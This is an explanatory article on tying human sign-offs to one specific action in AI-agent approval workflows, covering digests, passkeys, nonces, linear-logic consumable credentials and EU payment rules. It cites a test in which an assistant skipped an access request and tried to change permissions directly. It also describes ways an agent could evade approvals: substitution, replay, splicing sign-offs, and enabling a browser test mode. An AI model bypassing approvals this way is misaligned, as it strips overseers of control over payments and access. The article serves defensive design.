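# Tying Human Approvals to One Action in AI-Run Approval Workflows

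## Why an approval must be tied to one action

An approval workflow is a business process in which one or more people must agree before a particular step is taken, such as making a payment, changing a company's code or deleting records. AI agents now do part of the work around that step. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses which software tools to call and with what arguments, so it can prepare a payment without anyone typing one in. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval while running. People mostly approve single commands or calls, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), though some products ask for one decision on a whole plan or session.

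AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, written for companies that build agents on Amazon's cloud, allows read-only operations to run without human review and recommends one reviewer for low-risk changes. It recommends stricter review, which may mean several reviewers, for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

The agent proposes an action. The approvers review the proposal, and each one who agrees records a sign-off. Together, the sign-offs that company policy requires for the action make up its approval set. The executor, the component that holds the credential for the action, then checks the approvals and performs it. A long time can pass between proposal and execution. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the system saves a copy of the complete call, sends a request to the designated approvers, and lets the agent work on other tasks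 until an answer arrives and the saved call resumes.

### Who approves and who holds the credential

A credential is whatever the target system accepts as authority to act, such as a password, session token or key. Before agents, the approver often held the credential. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann et al., 2026) gives the example of merging code on GitHub, where the person who approved the merge typically also held the session token that authorised it. Approving and acting were nearly the same event, so nobody needed separate proof that the approval applied to that action. With an agent, the process that runs it may hold the merge credential while a person reads the changes somewhere else, so the merge can go through even if that person never agrees.

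Giving an agent a powerful credential is tempting because it makes the demonstration work. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a product developer describes a test of an assistant whose only job was to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant took only seconds to skip the request and try to change the permission directly, even though nobody was attacking it.

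Both accounts address this by taking the acting credential away from the agent and giving it to a separate executor. Bindschaedler and colleagues call this credential confinement, and their design depends on it because an agent that can still reach the credential can bypass any approval check. The approver usually does not need the credential either. In one pattern AWS describes, the approval application holds the credentials that resume a paused workflow, and the reviewer only uses the application.

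This arrangement is safer, but it creates a new problem. The executor's credential typically works for any payment the company can make, so only the approval record shows what a person agreed to. If that record is vague, the executor has broad power to make payments and little to check them against.

### Two attempts to pay Alder Ltd

Suppose an AI agent in an accounts department proposes paying 48,000 euros to Alder Ltd, a supplier. Company policy requires sign-offs from the controller, who answers for the company's accounts, and a compliance officer. In attempt 1, the controller signs but the compliance officer refuses because the file does not show who owns Alder. The agent finds an ownership document and starts attempt 2 with it. The compliance officer signs, but the controller has not yet answered in attempt 2.

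| | Controller | Compliance officer | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1 | signed | refused | closed without payment |
| Attempt 2 | no answer yet | signed | waiting |

No money should move at this point. Suppose the executor can look up only two lines attached to the Alder file, "approved by the controller" and "approved by the compliance officer". Four things can then go wrong.

*Substitution* means using the approval of one action to run a different one. For example, the controller approves a payment of 48,000 euros to Alder's usual account, but the executor receives an instruction to pay 84,000 euros, or to pay the same sum to another account. The line "approved by the controller" does not distinguish between these payments. Bindschaedler and colleagues make the same complaint about a log entry recording that Alice approved, because it does not identify what she approved,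 under which version of the policy, or at what point in the workflow. They add that a log describes past events, whereas the executor needs a condition it can test before the next action.

*Replay* is the use of the same approval for a second execution. Suppose attempt 2 succeeds and Alder gets its money. The two lines are still in the file the next morning, so a program that retries the payment after a network error can use them to pay Alder again.

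A *stale approval* is one whose supporting facts changed before the action ran. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an invoice whose vendor the company blocks after the approval. The payment still exactly matches what people approved, but it should no longer go through. *Agent-First Tool API* saves a full copy of the call while the approvers decide. This keeps the arguments fixed, but the company can still block the vendor before the payment runs.

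*Splicing* means combining sign-offs from different attempts into what looks like a complete set of approvals. For example, the executor takes the controller's sign-off from attempt 1 and the compliance officer's from attempt 2, finds both required roles present, and makes the payment.

An attacker who controls the agent could cause any of the four. Most also happen by accident, through a retry, a delay, or a query that fetches every sign-off on a file without filtering by attempt. Kodathala and colleagues, who also audited ten agent runtimes, cite findings of approvals in released agent products that did not match the action that ran.

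### Giving the action a fingerprint

Substitution is the easiest of the four to deal with, because the record can include the action itself. Programs commonly write such descriptions in JSON, a text format made of names and values. The Alder payment might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "payment.release",
  "payee": "Alder Ltd",
  "account": "ALDER-01",
  "amount": "48000.00",
  "currency": "EUR"
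}
```

Another program could write the same payment with the fields in a different order or with no line breaks. A person would see no difference, but a computer comparing the two texts character by character would. The parties therefore need a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing an action down. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, specify one for JSON: remove the whitespace between elements, sort the field names, write numbers and special characters by fixed rules, and encode the result as UTF-8. Here is the payment in that form, followed by a version with one changed field:

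```json
{"account":"ALDER-01","amount":"48000.00","currency":"EUR","payee":"Alder Ltd","type":"payment.release"}
{"account":"ALDER-02","amount":"48000.00","currency":"EUR","payee":"Alder Ltd","type":"payment.release"}
```

The amount is in quotation marks because JSON numbers in this scheme go through a floating-point format that can round them, so Rundgren and colleagues have money written as text. The canonicalizer does not interpret that text, so it treats "48000.00" and "48000.0" as different strings even though they are the same amount. The workflow's designer has to choose one format.

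A hash function then turns the canonical text into a digest, a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits however long the input is. According to *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (Dang, 2012), the federal standard published by NIST, the US national standards institute, digests can be used to detect whether a message has changed since they were computed, because any change will very probably change the digest and nobody can feasibly find two different messages with the same digest. The digest of a complete action description is the *action digest*. ALDER-01 and ALDER-02 have different action digests, so an executor will detect the switch if it recomputes the digest of the payment it receives and compares it with the digest in the sign-off.

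A digest check catches only changes to details that the description includes. If the agent's JSON had left out the account, both payments would have had the same digest and the executor would have allowed either one. For the same reason, a sign-off should usually cover the *action context*, which is the action together with the circumstances that the sign-off depends on, such as the service that will perform the action, the policy version, the state of the relevant records, the workflow run and the expiry time.

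### Showing who agreed

A digest identifies an action but not who approved it, because anyone can compute one. The approver links the digest to themselves by signing it digitally. They create the signature with a private key that they keep secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a signature provides assurance that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. The recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence, which NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* calls non-repudiation. An auditor can therefore check the controller's signature without relying on the payment department's database.

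Few controllers manage cryptographic keys by hand, but many people already have a passkey. A passkey is a key pair for one website or service, with the private key held in an authenticator such as a phone or a security key. Under W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the standard for passkeys, the server sends a challenge, normally a string of random bytes. The user confirms with a fingerprint or some other gesture, and the authenticator returns a signed answer, which the server checks against the public key it stored when the user registered. An ordinary sign-in works this way, and it shows only that the right person was there.

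If the server derives the challenge from the action digest, the same gesture signs an action. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes such an approval, in which the approver's device receives a summary of exactly one action and the passkey signs a hash of the corresponding data. Kodathala and colleagues point out that the authenticator signs the challenge without displaying it, so the controller sees only what the approval page shows. If the agent wrote that page, the page can show ALDER-01 while the passkey signs the digest for ALDER-02, and every later check will pass. Trusted software must therefore generate the on-screen text from the same description that goes into the digest.

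### Limiting an approval to one use and a short life

The controller's signature on the Alder payment will still verify next week, so signatures alone do not prevent replay.

The usual remedy starts with a nonce, a value issued for one use. NIST's glossary entry *nonce*, which collects definitions from many standards, includes fresh random values, timestamps and sequence numbers, and gives protection against replay as the usual purpose. The controller signs the nonce along with the digest. A repeated nonce shows that the executor has already handled the approval. To detect the repeat, the executor must keep a list of the nonces it has accepted, a requirement that is easy to overlook.

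An expiry time, also inside the signed data, limits how long an unused approval poses a risk. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), an individual draft for an internet standard, gives an example in which the approver's window is fifteen minutes. The facts can still change before an approval expires. A company can block Alder two minutes after the controller signs, for example, so the executor also has to check the current facts. In Biometric Update's worked example, the service that grants access rechecks just before acting that the employee is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard.

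Even with a list of used nonces, an approval can be used twice if two copies of the executor run at once. Copy A looks up the Alder approval and finds it unused. Copy B does the same before A has written anything. Both then mark it as used, and both pay. An atomic update prevents this. In one indivisible step, the database changes the status from unused to used and reports whether the change took place. However close together A and B arrive, only one can make the change, and the database reports to the other that nothing changed. To *consume* an approval is to mark it as used in this way, so that it can't authorise anything further.

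Schrock's draft limits its single-use guarantee to executors that share one store of consumed approvals. Two payment services with separate databases could each consume the same approval once, and Alder would receive 96,000 euros.

### Why the digest does not stop splicing

Even with all these mechanisms in place, the executor may still pay Alder too early. Both attempts concern the same payment of 48,000 euros to the same payee and account, so they have the same canonical text and therefore the same action digest. The controller's signature from attempt 1 and the compliance officer's signature from attempt 2 both verify against that digest. Both roles are present, and two different people signed.

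Separate nonces do not help, because attempt 1 never led to a payment, so the controller's nonce is still unused, and the compliance officer's is new. A fifteen-minute expiry would probably have ended the controller's sign-off before the ownership document turned up, but a company that allows three days, so that a travelling controller can answer, does not get that protection. The refusal from attempt 1 would reveal the problem if the executor saw it, but someone assembling an approval set has no reason to include it.

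The controller and, eventually, the compliance officer both approved this payment, but the controller's approval was based on the first file. The new document might show that Alder changed hands last month. That would satisfy compliance, because the owner is now identified, but alarm a controller who remembers the new owner's name from a bad debt. The refusal also closed attempt 1, and the agent asked the controller again because the earlier answer no longer counted. A company could reasonably let a controller's sign-off carry over to a later attempt, but somebody should choose that policy, and here the sign-off carries over only because two digests match.

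Adding the time of the request to the action description gives the two attempts different digests only if whoever starts attempt 2 writes a new time. An agent that resubmits the old description keeps the old digest. The sign-offs need something to show that they belong together, and the direct remedy is an *attempt identifier*, a random value that every sign-off in one attempt shares and no other attempt uses. Schrock's draft includes such a value in what each approver signs. It also includes a compulsory test based on the Alder situation, in which an implementation must refuse sign-offs from two attempts even when the action, policy, approvers and signatures all otherwise match.

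### At most once, exactly once, and with every approval

Even with a genuine approval set, the executor has to either pay first or consume the approval first. If it pays first and crashes before consuming the approval, the approval is still valid after the money has been sent, and the restarted executor pays again. If it consumes the approval first and then crashes, the approval is used up and Alder may have received nothing. Zhang and colleagues choose the second order. Their runtime claims the approval before the first step that has any effect, and the approval stays used up if a crash follows.

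That order gives *at most once* execution, meaning the payment goes out once or not at all. A missed payment is normally better than a duplicate, because people can approve an unpaid invoice again more easily than they can recover a duplicate transfer. If the payment is missed, Alder's invoice still needs to be paid.

*Exactly once* is a stronger guarantee, and the executor cannot provide it alone. Suppose the executor consumes the approval and sends the instruction to the bank, but the connection drops before the bank replies. The executor cannot tell whether the bank has paid or never received the instruction. If it retries, the bank may pay twice, and if it gives up, the payment may never be made. To retry safely, the executor attaches an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same on every retry, and the bank performs the request only once however often it arrives. The article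 in Biometric Update proposes a test for the same behaviour. The tester cuts the connection after the system has saved a request but before the agent gets the tracking number, sends the identical request again, and checks that only one request exists and that the original number comes back. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive the key from the approval record and acknowledge that exactly-once effects depend on how well this arrangement with the outside service holds. For example, a bank that discards keys after a day would not recognise a later retry and could pay again.

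Retrying under an idempotency key also does not reuse the approval. The executor consumed the approval once, for one payment, and retries only to determine what happened to that payment.

Neither promise ensures that the right people agreed. An executor could use an idempotency key correctly and pay Alder exactly once, on the compliance officer's sign-off alone. The executor must separately check against the policy that every required approval was used, since the agent could present an incomplete list of approvers as the full one.

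This condition also affects how the executor must consume sign-offs. Suppose the controller signs in attempt 2 and the payment goes out properly. If the executor consumes only the two sign-offs it used, the controller's signature from attempt 1 remains on file, unused and possibly unexpired. Together with a new compliance sign-off on an identical payment, such as next month's invoice, it could look like a valid set. The executor therefore has to consume the whole approval set in a single atomic update, and a refusal has to close its attempt so that no leftover sign-off from it can count again.

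## Consumable credentials: a logic in which approvals are used up

Offices that paid by cheque dealt with much of this on paper. One clerk filled in a voucher, a supervisor approved it, and a different clerk wrote the cheque. This is separation of duties: nobody has enough authority to commit a fraud alone. Sandhu (1988), in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*, proposed attaching to each computer record an expression that limits which steps people can take on it and turns into a history as they take them. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, applies the idea to the voucher. Here is the expression before anyone has acted, and again after two steps:

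```
before                     after two steps
prepare · clerk            prepare · Tom
approve · supervisor       approve · Dick
issue   · clerk            issue   · clerk
```

If Tom now tries to issue the cheque, the system rejects him because his name is already in the record. Sandhu had noticed that a paper form carries its own history, while a database usually keeps it in a separate audit trail. Keeping the history on the form helps prevent splicing, because a supervisor's signature on one voucher can't be used to complete another. A clerk who voids a voucher and starts a new one has to collect the signatures again.

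Sandhu also considered what should happen once programs make the decisions. He wanted to keep three separate programs to prepare, approve and issue the cheque, and to stop any one programmer from modifying all of them. Some people argued that a single program could do all three steps.

*Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)* (Thomas and Sandhu, 1997) added a count of uses. Its basic unit, the authorization-step, stands for one signature on a form. The step switches on certain permissions, each with its own count. Each action that needs a permission lowers that count, and the system switches the permission off when the count runs out. The permissions belong to one instance of the step and to the task that invoked it. Several steps can form a composite authorization, which becomes valid only when every step in a chosen critical set is valid. This comes close to an approval set, but Thomas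 and Sandhu left it to later work to find a way of making a whole set valid atomically.

In *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems*, Bowers, Bauer and colleagues (2007) addressed a harder case, in which different organisations issue approvals as signed files that anyone can copy. They wanted a way to use up several of these approvals together, even when no single database holds them all.

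### Proving that a payment is allowed

Their starting point was proof-carrying authorization, in which the requester, rather than the executor, works out whether the policy allows a request. The requester collects signed credentials, constructs a formal proof that they satisfy the policy, and sends both to the executor, which only has to check the proof. Searching for a proof can involve many dead ends, but checking one is mechanical. A faulty proof fails no matter who wrote it, so the executor doesn't need to trust the requester. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which deals with high-risk AI actions, describes the same split between an untrusted requester and a trusted verifier. This split would suit the Alder payment, since the agent could assemble the paperwork without gaining any power to approve the payment.

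The logic keeps what a person affirms separate from what is true. Garg, Bauer and colleagues explain in *A Linear Logic of Authorization and Knowledge*, the companion paper that develops the theory, that otherwise anyone could get access to a file just by affirming that they had it. The controller's signed statement that the company may pay Alder counts toward releasing money only because the company has signed a policy that gives weight to the controller's statements.

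### Not twice, and none left over

In ordinary logic, a rule called *contraction* allows a proof to use the same premise more than once, and another called *weakening* allows it to include premises it doesn't need. For example, a proof can use the fact that Alder is a supplier repeatedly, or list it as a premise and never use it. Both rules are harmless for facts, but contraction is wrong for a ten-dollar cheque, an example from Garg and colleagues. The signer affirms a willingness to pay ten dollars, and the payee may cash the cheque only once.

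Linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987, bans both contraction and weakening for linear premises, so a proof must use each one exactly once. For sign-offs, the ban on contraction means a proof can't use an approval twice, and the ban on weakening means it can't leave one unused. Some premises, such as the company's policy, should stay reusable, so the logic of Bowers and colleagues lists them separately from the use-once premises. In the notation below, reusable premises come before the semicolon, use-once premises come after it, and the conclusion follows the sign ⊢.

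Let C be the controller's sign-off, K the compliance officer's sign-off, and P the payment of 48,000 euros to Alder. The policy is C ⊸ (K ⊸ P), where the arrow ⊸ means that giving up what is on its left yields what is on its right. Leaving out the signatures, the proof is:

```
1.  policy ; C                     ⊢ C    basic rule
2.  policy ; K                     ⊢ K    basic rule
3.  policy ; P                     ⊢ P    basic rule
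4.  policy ; K, K ⊸ P              ⊢ P    from 2 and 3
5.  policy ; C, K, C ⊸ (K ⊸ P)     ⊢ P    from 1 and 4
6.  policy ; C, K                  ⊢ P    from 5, copying the policy
```

The basic rule proves a formula only when that formula is the sole item in the use-once list. Line 4 spends the compliance officer's sign-off and line 5 spends the controller's. Line 6 takes the policy from the reusable list, where it remains available for the next invoice. Nobody can complete a proof of any of these:

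```
policy ; C           ⊢ P         no compliance sign-off
policy ; C, K        ⊢ P ⊗ P     two payments from one pair of sign-offs
policy ; C, C, K     ⊢ P         a spare controller sign-off
```

Without K, applying the policy uses up C and then requires a proof of K from an empty list. For two payments (the sign ⊗ means both together), the proof has to divide C and K between them, and if one payment gets both, the other gets neither. Contraction would fix this by copying both sign-offs, which is the replay an executor has to prevent. The last attempt fails because one C is still in the list after the payment, which weakening would discard.

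That last failure doesn't solve the problem of the controller's leftover signature from attempt 1, because the requester chooses which credentials go into the proof. An agent holding a spare signature can leave it out, submit C and K, and keep the spare for next month. The "none left over" rule applies to the proof and not to the company's files, so something else still has to close attempt 1.

Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that affine logic, a close relative that allows a proof to discard premises, would prevent overuse equally well. They chose linear logic so that credentials couldn't silently disappear during a proof. For payment approvals, what matters most is the ban on contraction, the rule that would let a proof use the same premise more than once.

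A policy in this form also lets its author prove properties that hold for every possible sequence of events. Garg and colleagues do this for university course registration, where signing up for a course uses up a time slot, some of the student's credit allowance and a seat. They prove that a student's remaining credits plus the credits already registered always add up to the same total. A similar argument for the Alder policy would show that payments can never outnumber the controller's sign-offs or the compliance officer's. The machine-checked protocol for EMILIA receipts, a 2026 system, also uses linear facts, which rest on the same idea of consumption.

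### A service that must agree to each use

A proof checker can enforce these rules only within a single proof. The controller's sign-off is a string of bits, so the agent can put one copy in a proof today and another in a proof tomorrow. Each proof is correct and uses the sign-off exactly once, so something outside the logic has to count how many times the sign-off is used across proofs.

It is not obvious when the count should go up. The executor could consume a sign-off when it checks the proof, but then a valid proof could become invalid a minute later, and nobody could tell by reading it. The requester's software could instead consume the sign-off as soon as it tries using it in a proof, but most of these attempts fail, so the software would soon use up nearly every credential without getting anything done.

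Bowers and colleagues put the count between these points, after the requester has finished the proof and before the executor checks it. They call this step *ratification*. Each consumable credential names a *ratifier*, an online service that records its uses, and the credential is worthless in a proof until that service has agreed to the use. For Alder, suppose that the controller's sign-off names a server in the finance department and the compliance officer's names a server in compliance. The payment would then go through these steps:

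1. The agent asks the payment service to pay Alder. The service replies with the statement that the agent must prove, which includes a fresh nonce.
2. The agent finds the policy and the two sign-offs and builds the proof.
3. It sends the proof and the credentials to both ratifiers.
4. Each ratifier checks the proof and checks that its own sign-off is still unused. If both can go ahead, each records the use and returns a signed ratification.
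5. The payment service checks the signatures. It puts a sign-off in the use-once list only if a ratification for this particular proof accompanies it. Then it checks the proof and pays.

The ratification is a signature over the credential, the statement to be proved (with its nonce) and the proof itself. If it covered only the credential, the agent could copy the credential and its ratification into a later proof without contacting the ratifier again. Including the nonce ties the ratification to one request, but whoever finally honours the proof must still keep a record of the nonce. In a shopping example from Bowers and colleagues, the shopkeeper's bank records it so that the shopkeeper can't cash the same proof twice.

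Naming the ratifier inside the credential also covers the case that Schrock's draft leaves open, where two payment services keep separate stores. Both would have to submit the credential to the finance department's server, which would ratify it only once. The company has to keep that server running, since no payment can go out while it is down. The server doesn't have to store much, because it usually needs to keep a record of a credential only until the credential is used up or expires.

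A credential can permit more than one use, and the ratifier enforces the limit. In Bowers and colleagues' simplest example, the limit is one. Alice is out of town, and her student Bob needs a book from her office. She signs a credential that allows him to open the door once and names her ratifier. The ratifier ratifies Bob's first request and the door opens, but it does not ratify a second.

Bowers and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the linear logic even though the ratifiers count uses. First, a requester could use one ten-dollar credential twice in a single proof, so enforcing the limit also requires counting uses within proofs. Second, the logic lets a policy state that a credential can be used a fixed number of times without specifying how servers enforce that, so a company can change the servers and keep the policy.

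### All the sign-offs or none of them

An approval set with several ratifiers can be partly used up. In Garg and colleagues' registration example, a student has enough credits and the course has a free seat, but the student is already busy at that hour. If the system applies the registration rule piece by piece, it consumes the seat certificate and the credit certificate before it finds that the time slot is missing. The seat certificate was the only record of how many places remained, so nobody can join the course, and the student can't register for any other course either.

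The Alder payment could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the finance server records the controller's sign-off as used, and then the compliance server finds that someone has already used the compliance officer's. No payment goes out, but the controller has to sign again. An agent that kept submitting requests that were bound to fail could use up sign-offs as fast as people gave them.

Bowers and colleagues therefore require ratification to be atomic, meaning that either every ratifier records a use or none does. They achieve this with contract-signing protocols, which are designed for parties who don't trust each other and none of whom wants to sign first. Either every honest party ends up with a contract with all the signatures, or nobody does. The ratifiers run such a protocol among themselves, with their ratifications as the signatures, and each records a use only if the protocol succeeds.

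Most of these protocols rely on a trusted third party that can settle a dispute by completing a missing signature or cancelling the exchange. In the "optimistic" versions, the parties contact it only when something goes wrong. Bowers and colleagues warn against giving this role to the requester, who in most applications could misuse it to gain unlimited use of a credential. For the same reason, an AI agent that assembles the proof should not have this role. Bowers and colleagues suggest giving it to the component that checks the proof, or to the ratifiers acting jointly, which works if a majority of the ratifiers are honest.

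Atomic ratification protects the sign-offs until the proof is complete. The payment service may still refuse the request after that, perhaps because the account is short of money. Bowers and colleagues compare this to a rained-off baseball game, where the ticket holder expects a refund, and they leave the refund to arrangements outside the logic. To make such cases rarer, they suggest that the policy require one more consumable credential, in which the service that controls the resource confirms that the resource is available and promises to honour a valid proof. If the service can't make that promise at ratification, the step fails and no sign-offs are used up. If it promises and then refuses, the ratified proof is evidence for an arbiter.

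If the executor crashes between ratification and payment, the sign-offs stay used up, as with any executor that consumes before it pays.

### What the prototype cost to run

The project grew out of Grey, a system at Carnegie Mellon University that opens office doors from a smartphone. The team was installing it on two floors of a new building and planned to give phones to about 100 occupants. Grey already used proofs, but it couldn't express "open this door once". Bowers and colleagues built a prototype of the ratification protocol to make that possible.

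Bowers and colleagues ran each ratifier on its own 2.8 GHz Pentium 4 computer. Checking a proof with five reusable and five use-once credentials took about 50 milliseconds, and checking the digital certificates took another 45. Contract signing was slower than proof checking. With n ratifiers, the chosen protocol needs on the order of n³ messages in n² rounds, and each message carries a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the message is correctly formed without revealing the secrets behind it. Going from two ratifiers to five multiplies the messages by roughly sixteen. Their chart of total delay for two to five ratifiers has a scale that ends at two seconds. These figures are for runs in which nobody needed the third party. The prototype was mostly in Java, which they expected to improve on. They thought a typical request would depend on two consumable credentials at most.

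A delay of that size hardly matters in a workflow that waits hours for a controller to answer. The protocol's complexity is a better reason to hesitate. A company that keeps both Alder sign-offs in one database can consume them in a single atomic update and needs no contract signing. The protocol is worth the added complexity when the sign-offs belong to organisations that won't share a database, such as a company and its outside auditor.

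### Counting uses does not identify the attempt

Suppose the controller's sign-off from attempt 1 is a consumable credential that permits one payment of 48,000 euros to Alder. Attempt 1 ended without a payment, so the credential is unused. In attempt 2 the compliance officer signs an equivalent credential. The agent combines the two in the six-line proof above, which uses each sign-off exactly once and follows every rule of the logic, even though the approval set is spliced from two attempts. Both ratifiers find their credentials unused, and the payment goes out before the controller has seen the ownership document.

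Bowers and colleagues' notation has room for the missing detail. Their formula for an action contains the action, its parameters and a nonce that identifies the session. If the sign-offs include that nonce, the company can write its policy like this:

```
for every N:
  controller says pay(Alder, 48000, N)
    ⊸ (compliance officer says pay(Alder, 48000, N)
         ⊸ pay(Alder, 48000, N))
```

The nonce now identifies the attempt, and the same value of N must match in all three places. If a controller signs off on attempt n1 and a compliance officer on attempt n2, no value of N matches both approvals, so no proof exists.

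The logic doesn't require credentials to take this form. Alice's permission for Bob contains no nonce and works for whichever session he opens first, which is convenient for someone borrowing a book. The ratification does contain the session's nonce, but that only ties the *use* of a sign-off to one request. It can't show which request the controller had in mind when signing. In Bowers and colleagues' examples, the resource issues the nonce when the requester asks for access, after Alice has signed Bob's permission. For the Alder payment, the payment service would have to issue a new nonce at the start of each attempt, before either person signs.

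A ratifier could also refuse the old sign-off, since it has access to the whole proof and may withhold its agreement. But it would need information that attempt 1 had closed, which a count of uses doesn't provide.

Recent work on AI agents has found the same gap, where a service checks each piece of evidence but not whether the pieces belong together. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a support ticket with two approvals. Someone gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version but later withdraws it. A service that checks each item separately finds that approval 3 is live and, from the evidence issued with approval 4, that version 8 is current. It then makes the change, although version 8 has no live approval. Santos-Grueiro calls this evidence pooling and prevents it by requiring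 every claim to name the approval candidate it belongs to. Proofs in Lean, a program that checks mathematics, confirm that the rule works in the model if the services issuing the claims are honest and never reuse a candidate's identifier. The design also has single-use grants, which a service consumes in the same atomic operation as the change. A use limit on approval 3 would not have prevented the mistake, because nobody had used that approval yet.

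## Payments: an approval tied to amount and payee

For online payments, European law already requires an approval to match one amount and one payee. Articles 4 and 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) set out the rule as part of *strong customer authentication*. A bank or other payment provider must check at least two elements of different kinds: something the payer knows (such as a PIN), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). All the elements come from one person, so this is not a two-person approval.

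The check produces an authentication code. The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology, but its fourth recital (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018) mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as options. Article 4 requires that nobody can forge a code, work out a new one from an old one, or use a code to learn anything about the PIN or other elements. The bank must block further attempts, temporarily or permanently, after at most five consecutive failures.

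Article 4 also requires the bank to accept each code only once, which puts the duty on the executor, the party that moves the money. The article doesn't explain how to enforce this, so a bank with several servers still needs something like the atomic update described earlier. The rule also doesn't prevent a duplicate payment that has its own code. If the agent submits the Alder invoice twice and the controller confirms it twice, the bank receives two valid codes and may pay twice.

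### What the bank must show and check

Article 5 adds the requirements known as *dynamic linking*. Suppose the controller confirms the Alder payment in the bank's app:

1. The bank makes the controller aware of the amount, 48,000 euros, and of the payee, Alder Ltd.
2. The controller confirms, and this generates a code specific to that amount and payee.
3. The bank accepts the code only if it corresponds to the amount and payee the controller originally agreed to.
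4. Any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code.

An instruction to pay 84,000 euros, or to pay someone else, therefore fails. The bank must also protect the displayed information from tampering until it has used the code. A phone that both displays the payment and supplies one of the authentication elements is a particular risk, so Article 9 requires such devices to have separate secure environments and ways to detect altered software.

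Sometimes the payer doesn't know the final amount yet. For example, a hotel may block 300 euros on a guest's card at check-in and work out the bill later. For card payments like this, the code must be specific to the amount the guest agreed to have blocked.

For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and to the specified payees. Questions submitted to the EBA, the EU's banking authority, raise two practical problems with this. A batch file might contain thousands of account numbers, which a digest can handle because its length is fixed. The payer also can't realistically take in every payee in a long list while confirming it, and a digest doesn't help with that.

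The batch rule has a less obvious weakness, because its wording covers only the total and the payees, not the amount each payee receives. Suppose a batch pays 48,000 euros to Alder and 2,000 euros to a second supplier, Birch Ltd. If the agent swaps the two amounts, the total is still 50,000 euros and the payees are the same. A careful bank would link the code to each line, but the wording doesn't call for this.

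### What can change while the code stays valid

A single payment has a similar problem. Suppose Alder charges 48,000 euros every month. The controller checks the March invoice against the delivery and confirms the payment. The agent then changes the reference to the April invoice, for goods that haven't arrived. The amount and payee are the same, so the bank has no reason under Article 5 to reject the code. The agent could also change the payment date or take the money from a different company account.

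A bank can tie the code to more than the law requires, such as the full action digest. Agent Step-Up, a later design, extends the idea to every argument of an agent's tool call.

The payee also needs a careful definition, since a code linked only to the name Alder Ltd would work for any account in that name. In the EBA's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, a questioner asks whether the code could cover just a meaningful part of the payee's identifier. If it did, the check could not distinguish between two accounts whose identifiers share that part.

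Articles 4 and 5 also deal with one payer at a time. If the company requires a compliance officer's approval too, it needs a separate rule for combining the two approvals, and dynamic linking alone doesn't prevent splicing.

The EU is replacing PSD2, the directive behind this regulation. According to Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation*, negotiators reached a provisional agreement in November 2025, and the Council issued final compromise texts on 23 April 2026, with formal adoption expected later in the year. Dittmar & Indrenius' *PSD3 and PSR proposals close to adoption* says the texts could still change before formal approval. Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* says they enter into force twenty days after publication, and most of the new regulation applies 21 months later. Even if the texts had been published in April, that date would have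 been in February 2028, so banks will be working with the 2018 rules until at least then.

### A passkey that signs the payment details

A bank can meet the display and linking requirements in its own app, but many purchases happen on a merchant's website. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) specifies how the browser can show the payment and a passkey can sign it.

One way to approve an action with a passkey, described earlier, is to derive the challenge from the action digest. W3C considers it a misuse of the challenge to put payment details there, because the challenge exists to prevent replay. Each bank would also have to invent its own format, and an ordinary passkey request doesn't make the browser display the details. Secure Payment Confirmation keeps the random challenge and puts the payment in separate fields. For Alder, the main parts of the signed data might look like this:

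```json
{
  "type": "payment.get",
  "challenge": "random value from the bank",
  "origin": "https://alder.example",
  "payment": {
    "rpId": "bank.example",
    "topOrigin": "https://alder.example",
    "payeeName": "Alder Ltd",
    "payeeOrigin": "https://alder.example",
    "total": {"currency": "EUR", "value": "48000.00"},
    "instrument": {
      "displayName": "Company card",
      "details": "****1234",
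      "icon": "https://bank.example/card.png"
    }
  }
}
```

The bank sends the merchant a challenge and the identifiers of the payer's passkeys. The merchant passes these to the browser along with the payee, amount and card. The browser itself draws the confirmation screen, and scripts on the merchant's page can't bypass it or alter the data to be signed. The payer confirms with a fingerprint or similar gesture, and the merchant sends the signed result to the bank.

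The bank still has to compare every field with what it expects, because the merchant supplied the details. In W3C's example, a dishonest merchant tells the bank that a purchase costs 100 dollars but gives the browser a price of 1 dollar. The payer sees 1 dollar and approves it, and the signature is valid. The bank catches the fraud only if it compares the signed total with the amount the merchant requested.

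The "type" field also needs checking, because a bank may let customers use the same passkey to log in and to pay. An attacker who runs a shop could then take a customer's signed payment and submit it to the bank's login page. If the bank checks the signature but not the type, it accepts the payment approval as a login and lets the attacker into the account.

A synced passkey can exist on several devices at once, so some regulators may not accept it as proof that the payer has a particular phone. The browser can therefore add a second signature with a key that stays on one device. The bank must check the passkey's signature as well, or an attacker could substitute a device key of their own.

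Secure Payment Confirmation covers more than amount and payee, but it has no field for an invoice number or a list of goods. It identifies the payee by a display name, a web address or both, so it doesn't specify which of Alder's accounts gets the money. The switch from the March invoice to the April one would still go through unless the bank detected it some other way.

The specification also defines a test mode in which the browser acts as if the user had seen and accepted the details. A company that lets agents operate a browser through the automation interface that controls this mode has to stop them from switching it on.

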